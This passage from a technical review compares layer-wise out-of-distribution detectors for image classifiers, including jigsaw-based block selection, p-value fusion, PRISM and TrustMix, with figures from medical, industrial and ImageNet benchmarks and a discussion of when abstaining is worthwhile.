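Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, make their own outliers by cutting each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the nine pieces like a jigsaw puzzle. Their score is not a distance but the average strength of a block's activations,

F(x) = (1/M) × the sum over channels m of √( the sum over positions (i, j) of max(h_m(i, j), 0)² ),

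where h_m is the grid of channel m and M is the number of channels. A low value means an unfamiliar image. The procedure for choosing the block has three steps:

1. Compute F for every training image and for its shuffled copy, at every block.
2. At each block, divide the first value by the second and average this ratio over the images.
3. Use the block with the largest average ratio.

In six networks, this method picked the last block twice, the second-to-last three times and the third-to-last once. For a WideResNet-28 trained on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 over six OOD datasets was 13.5%, compared with 28.7% for the energy score, the next-best method. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, the energy score did better (39.1% against 48.7%).

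The choice of artificial outlier probably determines which depth is selected. Shuffling the pieces of an image keeps the colours and textures inside each piece but destroys the arrangement of the object. Shallow layers have little to react to apart from the new edges between pieces, so the ratio favours late blocks almost by construction. Yu and colleagues chose jigsaws because they consider new classes the hardest OOD data. With blurred or noisy copies, the ratio might well favour another block. The chest X-ray experiments also suggest that the best depth depends on the outlier, since artificial squares and rings were easiest to detect at different depths of one network.

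*EOOD* (2025) also uses jigsaws to select a block, with a ratio based on entropy. It selected the tenth block of a WideResNet-28, which normally has 12. The choice was the same for puzzles of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 pieces, but all three destroy the same kind of information.

Yu and colleagues' detector performed much worse on medical and industrial images. Krumpl and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 93.3% for a CIFAR-10 network, 54.6% on the medical tasks and 36.0% on the industrial ones. With a ResNet-18 trained on industrial images and ordinary photographs as the outliers, the AUROC was 2.5%, so the score separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. The photographs probably contain more detail and activate more channels. A Mahalanobis score at the same block would not depend on the direction of the difference, because it increases whether activations are unusually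 strong or unusually weak, but the preference for late blocks would remain.

### A separate detector for each part of the network

Anthony and Kamnitsas avoid choosing a depth by using the four-branch detector from their chest X-ray tests. A new branch starts wherever the network reduces the resolution of its grids. Each branch sums the standardised scores of its layers, and the system flags an image if any branch's sum exceeds that branch's threshold.

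The table gives AUROCs in percent for scores computed only from ReLU outputs. For the women's scans, Anthony and Kamnitsas also perturbed the input slightly, by an amount they tuned on OOD scans.

| Network | OOD scans | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Branch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Pacemakers | 63.6 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| VGG-16 | Pacemakers | 61.2 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Women | 64.9 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
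| VGG-16 | Women | 63.8 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 78.0 |

The best branch did about as well as the best single module. Choosing among four branches is easier than choosing among dozens of modules, but it still requires knowing the shift.

Anthony and Kamnitsas tested all four branches together on a ResNet-18 trained on scans of men without devices, trying to detect both women's scans and scans with pacemakers. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of ID scans accepted and the share of OOD scans flagged. Guessing gives 50%.

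| Detector | Both shifts | Women | Pacemakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, without the last hidden layer | 67.64 | 64.63 | 70.37 |
| Optimised weights | 68.14 | 64.89 | 70.90 |
| Four branches, each with its own threshold | 71.40 | 67.26 | 75.16 |

The branches lead by about three points, but a grid search set their four thresholds on these same two OOD tasks, so Anthony and Kamnitsas call the result an upper bound. They leave practical ways of setting the thresholds to future work. Even with OOD data, optimising the weights of a single weighted sum gained only half a point over equal weights, so one such sum could hardly be improved for both shifts at once.

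### False alarms from several detectors

Without OOD data, one can still set each threshold by deciding how many ID inputs to flag by mistake. These mistakes add up. If four detectors each flag 5% of ID inputs and their errors are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

Keeping the total at 5% requires a rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/4) ≈ 1.3% for each detector.

Scores from one network are rarely independent, because each layer computes its features from earlier ones. If all four detectors always flagged the same inputs, the total would stay at 5%. For Gaussian scores, it would be about 14% if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, and about 9% if every pair had a correlation of 0.9. Positive correlation like this makes the 1.3% rule stricter than necessary. In the worst case, the detectors never flag the same input and the total is 20%, so a rate of 1.25% each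 keeps the total at or below 5% whatever the correlation.

A less wasteful solution is to standardise the four scores, take the largest for each held-out ID image, and set a single threshold that 5% of these maximum scores exceed. This threshold automatically accounts for the correlation between the scores. The multi-branch detector would then need only ID data.

With stricter thresholds, the detectors also miss more OOD inputs. Suppose the four scores are independent and Gaussian, and the total false-alarm rate is 5%. The threshold is then 1.64 standard deviations above the ID mean for a single detector, but 2.23 for each detector when four are used together. The table gives the percentage of OOD inputs detected when a shift raises the scores but not their spread.

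| Where the shift shows | One detector, at a depth that responds | Four detectors, any of which can raise the alarm | Sum of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one depth, by 2 standard deviations | 64 | 43 | 26 |
| At all four depths, by 1 standard deviation each | 26 | 37 | 64 |

In the first row, a single detector at any of the other three depths would catch only 5%. Separate detectors are therefore better at catching a shift confined to one depth, while a sum is better at catching a weak shift present at every depth.

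### Converting each layer's score to a p-value

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, put all layers on the same scale by replacing each score with a p-value, the share of ID images that score at least as high. A p-value of 0.02 is equally unusual at a layer with 64 features and at one with 512. The Mahalanobis version of their method works as follows:

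1. For each class, record the Mahalanobis scores of its training images at every layer.
2. For a new image, find the p-value q_ℓ at each layer ℓ, using the class that the network predicts.
3. Combine the p-values with Fisher's statistic, T = −2 × the sum over layers of ln q_ℓ.
4. Compare T with its values for ID images to get one final p-value, and flag the image if this is below the chosen rate.

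Fisher's statistic behaves like the sum in the table above. Simes's test instead sorts the m p-values, multiplies the i-th smallest by m/i and keeps the lowest result, so one extreme layer can decide the outcome. For example, if one of four independent layers has a p-value of 0.001 and the others have 0.5, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 0.021 and Simes's test gives 0.004. If all four have 0.1, Fisher's method gives 0.018 and Simes's test gives 0.1.

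Correlation between layers also matters here, because the textbook formula for Fisher's method assumes independence. Two independent layers with p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.056, but if the second layer repeats the first, the combined p-value should still be 0.1. Haroush and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring layers, and in a DenseNet also between distant ones, so they estimated the distribution of T from ID images instead of using the formula.

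If these images were not used to train the network, this method, unlike the other options, guarantees that an image from a known class has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm at the 5% level, on average over possible held-out sets. The guarantee requires computing a final p-value for every class and keeping the largest. Testing only the predicted class takes less computation but gives a weaker bound, because the prediction may be wrong. With 90% accuracy, the bound is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Neither version guarantees how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

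The Mahalanobis version detected 86.7% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate (an FPR95 of 13.3%), averaged over 18 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. The weighted sum from the 2018 paper, tuned without real OOD data, detected 83.9% in the same table, but 86.1% in another table in the paper.

Which method does better on average also depends on the dataset. Twelve of the 18 combinations use the resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN files, whose aliasing shallow layers detect easily. On these, the p-value method averages 95% and the weighted sum 86%. On the other six, which involve only CIFAR images and house numbers, the p-value method averages 70% and the weighted sum 80%. The p-value method's worst result was 22.9%, for house numbers with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100.

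The covariance matrices may be part of the problem. Using a random quarter of the channels at each layer, which makes the matrices much smaller, raised the average to 88.2% and the worst case to 36.0%. When each class had its own covariance matrix, the method detected none of the OOD images for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

Haroush and colleagues prefer a version that doesn't use covariance. It takes the maximum of each channel, then combines the channels with Simes's test and the layers with Fisher's. It detected 96.4% of outliers on average, compared with 64.7% for the best version that used a single layer near the end of the network. These figures come from the same 18 combinations, so they are also partly due to the aliasing.

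The method was weak when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 served as each other's OOD data. Giving the final layer 25% of the total weight instead of 5% raised the average AUROC on these tests from 70.0% to 75.6%, but lowered it from 99.0% to 98.4% on the original 18 tests. The maximum softmax probability still did better on the CIFAR pairs, at 82.0%. These results fit the working rule, since the two datasets look alike and differ mainly in their classes.

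P-values also have limited resolution. With 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. An image slightly beyond all the ID images gets the same value as one a hundred times farther out. When Haroush and colleagues put half the weight on the final layer of the CIFAR-100 ResNet, so many ID and OOD images tied at the lowest value that detection at a 5% false-alarm rate fell to zero.

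### Joining the features before measuring distance

PRISM, the method of Krumpl and colleagues, computes one score from all depths at once. It averages each layer's output into a vector z_ℓ, divides the vector by its length so that no layer dominates, and joins the results:

z = [ z_1/|z_1| , z_2/|z_2| , … , z_L/|z_L| ].

For a ResNet-50, the outputs of the four main stages give 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,840 features. PCA on the training images then finds the 512 directions in which the joined vectors vary most. If the columns of W hold these directions and μ is the overall mean, a new image splits into

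u = Wᵀ(z − μ) and r = (z − μ) − Wu,

its coordinates within the 512 directions and the remainder outside them. The projected term is an ordinary Mahalanobis score on u, with class means μ_c and a shared covariance Σ computed from the training images' coordinates. The residual term is the squared length of r. PRISM multiplies the two:

score = [ min over c of (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ_c) ] × |r|².

The residual keeps the low-variance directions that PCA would discard. A Mahalanobis score on all 3,840 features would divide the deviation along each of these directions by its tiny variance, which magnifies noise, whereas the residual weights them all equally. Multiplying the two terms means they don't need a common scale. If an ordinary image has a projected term of 500 and a residual of 0.02, the product is 10, and doubling either term doubles it. But an image with twice the usual projected term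 and half the usual residual gets the same score as an ordinary one.

Joining the features before scoring can reveal unusual combinations of features from different layers. In the first section's example of two features with variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the point (1, −1) had a score of 20. If one feature came from a shallow layer and the other from a deep one, scoring the layers separately would give an unremarkable 1 for each, so detecting the mismatch requires scoring both features together.

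Krumpl and colleagues' comparisons suggest that this step matters most. The table gives averages in percent over ImageNet-1K and the medical and industrial benchmarks.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised penultimate features | 88.4 | 39.4 |
| One score per layer, equally weighted | 90.1 | 32.1 |
| One Mahalanobis score on the joined features | 92.8 | 24.8 |
| PRISM, projected term only | 92.2 | 29.0 |
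| PRISM, residual term only | 88.6 | 31.9 |
| PRISM, both terms | 93.5 | 23.7 |
| PRISM without length normalisation | 87.9 | 36.8 |

Combining separate scores from several layers raised AUROC by 1.7 points over the penultimate layer, and joining the layers' features into one vector instead raised it by another 2.7. If the separate scores were added raw with equal weights, the widest layers had too much influence, and part of the second gain comes from scale. Applying PCA and multiplying the projected and residual terms adds less than a point to the plain Mahalanobis score on the joined vector. On the medical benchmark, the residual term alone (95.7%) beat the full method (94.9%), but on ImageNet it was far worse than the projected term (76.4% against 89.9%).

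PRISM is ID-only in that it estimates everything from each task's ID images and uses 512 directions for every task. Its design might still be partly fitted to the benchmarks, because Krumpl and colleagues compared its variants on the benchmarks' OOD data. The number of directions, at least, made little difference, with average AUROC staying between 93.0% and 93.5% from 128 to 768 directions.

### Where PRISM gains and where it loses

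With the CIFAR networks included, PRISM's overall AUROC was 93.92%. The best detector that used only penultimate features, the length-normalised Mahalanobis score, reached 89.13%, and MDSEns reached 89.01%. Most of the lead came from medical images, where PRISM beat the penultimate features by 10.8 points, compared with 3.2 on natural images and 0.4 on industrial ones.

A third of each task's average comes from what Krumpl and colleagues call extreme-OOD images, such as ordinary photographs shown to a classifier of tissue slides. PRISM separates most of these almost perfectly, but few applications depend on detecting them, so the near-OOD results are more informative. The table gives AUROCs in percent, and the industrial tasks use a ResNet-18.

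| Training data | Length-normalised penultimate features | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 80.9 | 76.1 |
| MIDOG (tissue slides) | 63.1 | 76.2 |
| PhaKIR (surgical video) | 56.5 | 85.4 |
| OASIS-3 (brain scans) | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| ICONIC-444 (industrial images) | 90.5 | 91.5 |

The two large gains are on tissue slides and surgical video, where the near-OOD images usually come from another scanner or video source. On ImageNet, where the near-OOD images show new classes similar to the training classes, the extra layers made detection worse. For SSB-hard, the AUROC was 68.8% with PRISM and 75.4% with penultimate features alone. The gains and the loss both agree with the working rule. Fusion does not remove the trade-off between depths, because the shallow features add variation that can hide a signal present only in the last layer.

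PRISM also trails some other detectors. MDSEns, calibrated on OOD images from the same sources, reached 98.4% on the medical benchmark against PRISM's 94.9%. The Gram-matrix score, which also uses many layers, did slightly better than PRISM on the industrial tasks with a ResNet-18 (97.6% against 96.6%). PRISM is still weak on medical near-OOD data, despite its gains there. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it accepted 78% of the near-OOD tissue images and 75% of the near-OOD surgical frames.

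PRISM's strength is its consistency. Across 140 tests, its average rank among 23 detectors was 3.0, compared with 6.3 for each of the next two. The difference was statistically significant in Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, but many of the 140 tests share networks or images and so are not really independent.

### Learning from the inputs as they arrive

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes DART, a method that learns from the unlabelled inputs a system receives in use, some of which may be OOD. At each of several layers, DART keeps one average feature vector for inputs that seem familiar and one for inputs that don't, and updates both with every batch. It scores an input at each layer by its relative Euclidean distance to the two averages, then takes the mean of these scores.

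The reason for using several layers is again that the shift is unknown. In a test with CIFAR-100 as ID data and LSUN as OOD data, both with the same corruption, random noise made the two harder to separate in the late layers, while blur made them harder to separate in the early ones. The detector should ignore this corruption, but it can make any single layer less reliable.

DART needs no training data once it is running, but it needs a stream that contains OOD inputs. In the main tests, OOD inputs made up half of every batch. The method divides each batch into two groups, so in a stream with no OOD inputs it could treat the least typical ID inputs as OOD.

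### Data, cost and what an alarm reveals

| Method | Data needed to set it up | Distances per image | What an alarm reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block chosen with jigsaws | Training images and shuffled copies | None, or one set if used with a Mahalanobis score | Nothing about depth |
| Four branches | Training images, plus OOD scans for the published thresholds | One set per layer | Which part of the network responded |
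| P-values | Training images, plus held-out ID images for the guarantee | One set per layer | How unusual the image is at each layer |
| PRISM | Training images | One set in total | The nearest class, and whether the distance or the residual is large |

A "set" here means the distances to all the class means, of which there are a thousand for ImageNet-1K. The difference in running time can be large. Haroush and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distances at every convolutional layer of MobileNet-V2, a small network for mobile devices, and needed 28.7 milliseconds per image, while running the network itself took 12.4. Krumpl and colleagues report that PRISM added less than 1% to the running time of a ResNet-50 for batches of at least 16 images. The ratio between these figures is not a fair comparison of the methods because the networks, hardware and code differ, but PRISM avoids most of the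 computation by measuring distances once, in 512 dimensions.

Separate scores are easier to interpret. If only the first branch flags an image, an operator might check the scanner settings before looking for an unknown disease, although the pacemaker results show that depth is an unreliable guide to the cause. PRISM's projected term mixes the layers, but its residual term is a sum of squares over the joined features, so one could sum the squares for each layer separately to see how much each contributes to the residual.

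## When detecting a change of appearance helps and when it does not

Combining layers from different depths removes the need to predict the shift, but someone still has to decide which shifts the detector should flag. A system might abstain on anything that differs from its training data, only on classes it never learned, or only where its answer is probably wrong. Four photographs shown to a classifier trained on cats and mice illustrate how these goals differ.

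| Photograph | Flag any departure from training data | Flag only new classes | Flag likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat, classified as a cat | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Blurred cat, classified as a mouse | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| Sharp dog | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Sharp cat, classified as a mouse | Accept | Accept | Flag |

A shallow layer that responds to blur helps with the first goal but causes false alarms under the second. Few of the AUROCs in earlier sections show whether abstaining would have prevented a wrong answer. The liver scan results are an exception, because Woodland and colleagues defined an OOD scan as one that the network outlined poorly.

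### Rulers and annotations

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, measured how well artefacts and errors were detected on the same images. They sorted two public collections by hand, picking out skin photographs that show a ruler and breast ultrasound scans that have annotations. They trained networks on 90% of the remaining, artefact-free images, to recognise moles in the skin photographs and to distinguish normal, benign and malignant ultrasound scans. They used the 250 ruler photographs and 228 annotated scans as OOD data. Like the pacemakers in their earlier work, these artefacts are covariate shifts that carry no useful information about the disease.

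They computed the Mahalanobis score at the fifth module, close to the input, because their earlier experiments had suggested that early layers detect such artefacts best. That was true of the artificial squares, but the pacemakers were easiest to detect much later in the network. They don't report how well deeper layers detect the rulers, so the figures below may understate how well the score can detect them.

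The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over five training runs. For errors, the AUROC is the probability that a wrong diagnosis gets a more anomalous score than a correct one.

| Images | Network | Artefacts, Mahalanobis | Artefacts, softmax confidence | Errors, Mahalanobis | Errors, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet-18 | 76.9 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| Skin | VGG-16 | 72.5 | 51.9 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
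| Breast | ResNet-18 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 66.3 |
| Breast | VGG-16 | 72.5 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 62.4 |

The Mahalanobis score led by 20 to 28 points at detecting artefacts but trailed at detecting errors. It trailed by only two points with the ResNet-18 on skin images, but it was little better than guessing on the breast scans, where the comparison used only about 55 held-out ID scans. Softmax confidence was not a good guide to errors either, and ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly.

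Moving to another layer would probably not help with errors. Anthony and Kamnitsas report that the Mahalanobis score had the same weakness at every layer they applied it to, though they give no figures. The relative Mahalanobis distance was 7 to 20 points worse than the plain score at detecting artefacts in all four cases, as one would expect at an early layer, where the class means may nearly coincide.

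### Removing the artefact

To find out whether an artefact had influenced a diagnosis, Anthony and Kamnitsas made a copy of each OOD image with the artefact removed. They marked the artefact's pixels, replaced them with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They avoided generative models, which might have introduced a new artefact or changed the true diagnosis. Comparing the network's diagnoses of the two versions shows whether it was right on both, on neither, only with the artefact or only without it.

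Some diagnoses were right only because of the artefact. The network could also be as confident on images with an artefact as on ordinary images, perhaps because the artefact resembled a pattern that was associated with one of the diagnoses in training. Softmax confidence therefore hardly detected the artefacts.

They then filtered the VGG-16's predictions, using thresholds set on held-out ID images. Filtering by softmax confidence made the remaining diagnoses more accurate, but the proportion of images with artefacts stayed about the same. Among those images, the share that the network got right only because of the artefact increased. These answers improve a score based only on errors, although they could become errors at a clinic that uses rulers for different kinds of lesion. Filtering by the Mahalanobis score removed more of the images with artefacts, but the remaining diagnoses could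 be less accurate than before filtering, even on ID images.

Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend applying both filters, first the Mahalanobis score and then softmax confidence. The remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them depended on artefacts, but the system abstained more often. If both thresholds are fixed in advance, the order of the filters doesn't matter, because an image has to pass both. Keeping the scores separate does matter, because if they were added together, high confidence could cancel out a large distance, and an artefact that raises confidence could go undetected.

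### Should a familiar object in an unfamiliar style raise an alarm?

Many changes of appearance do no harm. In Yang and colleagues' ImageNet-OOD experiments, the classifier predicted the same class for the zoomed photograph of an ostrich with 98% confidence, although several detectors ranked it as much less familiar. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that detectors should accept such images. In a full-spectrum evaluation, the ID test set includes images of known classes that look different from the training data, and only new classes count as OOD.

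They tested how this affects a shallow detector by training a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and building a score from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer. With only MNIST digits as ID data, the AUROC was above 99.7% on all six OOD datasets. When house numbers and digits from another handwritten collection also counted as ID, the average AUROC on the same OOD images fell to 70.3% for near-OOD and 72.6% for far-OOD data.

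The size of the penalty depends on the mix of ID images. If a share w of them looks like the training data, then

AUROC = w × AUROC(ordinary) + (1 − w) × AUROC(shifted),

where each term on the right compares one group of ID images with the OOD images. Consider a detector that separates ordinary images perfectly but can't tell shifted ones from new classes. It scores 75% if half the ID images are ordinary and 60% if only a fifth are. In the digit test, MNIST supplied 10,000 of the 45,330 ID images.

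Zhang and colleagues ran a full-spectrum evaluation on ImageNet-1K by adding corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and a newly collected set of photographs to the ID test images. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10%. They argue that flagging these added images as OOD is undesirable because a person would not call an odd-looking dog something new, and because a system that abstains on it wastes the classifier's ability to recognise it.

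The second reason holds only if the classifier recognises the dog. A ResNet-50's accuracy was 76.2% on the ordinary images but 54.4% on the combined set. About 50,000 of the 95,000 images in the combined set are shifted, so accuracy on those alone must have been about 35%. If a detector flagged all the shifted images, each of those alarms would count as false under the full-spectrum standard, yet about two-thirds of them would have prevented a wrong answer.

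A shallow layer can also help a detector to ignore appearance. The score that Yang and colleagues propose for full-spectrum detection, SEM, is

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n),

where p(x) is the density of the deep features, p(x_n) is the density of the first-layer statistics, and high values mean familiar. If an image is unusual only in style, both terms are low and the difference stays near its usual value. This assumes that content and style vary independently and that the deep features contain both.

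On the digits, SEM had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.5%, against 69.8% for the Mahalanobis score. Most of the gain came from a different model of the deep features, which reached 87.3% without the subtraction. The subtraction mattered more on far-OOD data, where it raised the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%. But discounting style can also make SEM miss a new class that looks very different. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, SEM accepted 99.7% of handwritten digits as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, compared with 84.6% for the Mahalanobis score.

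Gutbrod and colleagues object to pooling ordinary and shifted images. They would measure detection and generalisation separately, because medical training data are often too scarce for a classifier to cope with every new scanner. Detecting the change may then be more useful than tolerating it. Their benchmark therefore tests whether a detector can tell shifted images of known classes from ordinary ones. Sensitivity to such shifts raises a detector's score on this benchmark but lowers it in a full-spectrum evaluation.

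Gutbrod and colleagues decide which changes are mild by asking whether one could reasonably expect the classifier to become unreliable, rather than by looking at labels alone. The CT scans in their brain benchmark show the same people as the MRI scans and have the same two possible diagnoses, but they count as near-OOD because shrinkage of the brain is harder to see on CT.

By that criterion, part of the dispute depends on whether each classifier stays accurate when the appearance changes. For Lambert and colleagues' tumour scans from another centre, alarms would have been a nuisance because the networks still worked well. If accuracy had dropped, the same alarms would have been useful, even without any new class.

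### Do feature distances answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A feature-based detector tests whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. They argue that this is different from testing whether the input comes from another distribution, and that no adjustment to the score can make the two tests equivalent.

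One reason is that a new class can have the same features as a known one. In a ResNet-18 trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 53.7%. On ImageNet, such overlap was measured by training a linear classifier on features labelled as ID or OOD and treating whatever it could not separate as an error that no feature-based detector could avoid. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer.

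The other reason is that only some directions in the feature space distinguish a given OOD dataset from ID data, while the Mahalanobis distance uses them all. Li and colleagues applied PCA to ID and OOD features together and kept whichever number of components worked best. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But for a small vision transformer, the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other datasets, so one cannot choose which directions to keep from ID data alone.

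The choice of layer affects both problems. The experiments mainly use penultimate features, and a dog whose features resemble those of cats at that layer may still differ from them at an earlier one. Using more layers can therefore reduce the overlap, but it also adds directions that are irrelevant to the shift, as PRISM's loss on new ImageNet classes suggests. The Mahalanobis distance can also outperform the linear classifier. If OOD features have the same mean as ID features but spread out more widely in every direction, a linear classifier does no better than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance detects many of them.

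Li and colleagues also tested a sum of standardised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum helped some models on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. These results don't count against using the two scores in sequence, because Li and colleagues measured only the detection of OOD inputs, while Anthony and Kamnitsas added softmax confidence to catch errors.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) qualifies the critique. It traces one very poor result to a benchmark whose OOD set contained a class from the training data. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so at least some of the apparent failure came from the benchmark rather than the detector.

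The objection is weaker when the detector should flag any departure from the training data, because unusual features are then close to what it should find. Li and colleagues point out that designers want a classifier's predictions to stay the same under mild changes of appearance, which conflicts with using those predictions to detect the changes. They found that training a ResNet-18 to be uncertain about outliers lowered its accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%. A distance computed at a shallow layer avoids much of this conflict, because shallow features can change with blur while the prediction stays the same.

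### Reducing trust gradually

*TrustMix* uses the Mahalanobis distance to adjust a pretrained model's prediction instead of deciding whether to abstain. In its basic form, the adjusted prediction is

p(y|x) = T(x) p_f(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) p_0(y|x),

where p_f is the model's prediction, p_0 is a fallback chosen in advance, and T(x) is a trust weight between 0 and 1 that never rises as the distance grows. Suppose the model gives a disease a probability of 98% and the fallback gives it 30%. With a trust weight of 0.9 the result is 91%, and with a weight of 0.2 it is 44%. For classifiers, the method mixes the class outputs before the softmax step instead of the probabilities.

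In deep image networks, the distance is an average over several depths, such as the four main stages of a ResNet-152 or all 12 blocks of a ViT-B/16 and its final normalisation. Each depth has one mean and one covariance, computed from all the training data regardless of class. Because the average uses raw distances, some depths contribute more than others. With channel-averaged features, the last stage of a ResNet-152 contributes about 53% of a typical in-distribution image's total and the first stage about 7%.

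A small network learns how quickly trust should fall as distance grows, using labelled ID data that the model did not see in training. It needs no OOD examples because ID inputs also vary in distance, and the model tends to do worse on the more distant ones. Removing the most distant inputs from this data usually harmed predictions on OOD data more than removing the same number at random.

Across nine tasks, inputs with a larger distance tended to have a larger loss, meaning the model gave the right answer less probability. The rank correlation was 0.39 for ImageNet and ranged from 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power to 0.49 for a task with face photographs. The distance therefore helps somewhat to predict errors, which seems to conflict with the results for rulers and annotations. The type of shift may explain the difference. The tests on CIFAR and ImageNet used the most severe corruption,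 which causes many errors, whereas a ruler can be easy to detect without changing the diagnosis.

The adjustment often reduced expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, TrustMix reduced it from 28.8% to 19.2% for a WideResNet-28. On corrupted ImageNet images, TrustMix reduced it from 2.8% to 2.1% for the ViT-B/16 but raised it from 4.0% to 6.9% for the ResNet-152. The method assigns the same trust to harmless and harmful changes at the same distance, because trust depends only on distance.

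### Choosing a depth for a decision to abstain

If a wrong answer costs C and an abstention costs c, abstaining is worthwhile when

P(error | x) > c/C.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as sending a scan to a specialist, so the system should abstain when its chance of error exceeds 5%. If a new scanner raises the error rate from 3% to 4%, the system should still answer, but if the rate rises to 15%, it should abstain. The layer that detects the new scanner best may therefore be a poor choice, because it flags the new scans equally in both cases.

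Softmax confidence is the natural starting point for catching errors. A Mahalanobis distance is worth adding at the layer where it best predicts the errors that confidence misses. One could look for that layer by comparing each layer's distance with the model's loss on labelled ID images, much as *TrustMix* does with its averaged distance. However, ID images differ only mildly from the training data, so the best layer for them may not be the best for a severe shift.

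The case for deep features is stronger when a system should react only to new classes, such as one that collects photographs of unknown species. Shallow scores would flag many photographs of familiar species in unusual light. Deep features can also respond to style, so designers should test the system on images of known classes whose appearance has changed, whichever layer they use.

The cost rule can't be applied to a new scanner until someone has measured the classifier's error rate on it. A hospital might abstain on all scans from that scanner while staff check the classifier on some labelled ones. Detecting these scans requires one or more layers that are sensitive to the change of scanner. If the classifier proves accurate, staff can add the labelled scans to the data used to compute the class means and covariance. The scanner's typical appearance then counts as familiar, and the same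 layers can still be used to detect other changes.
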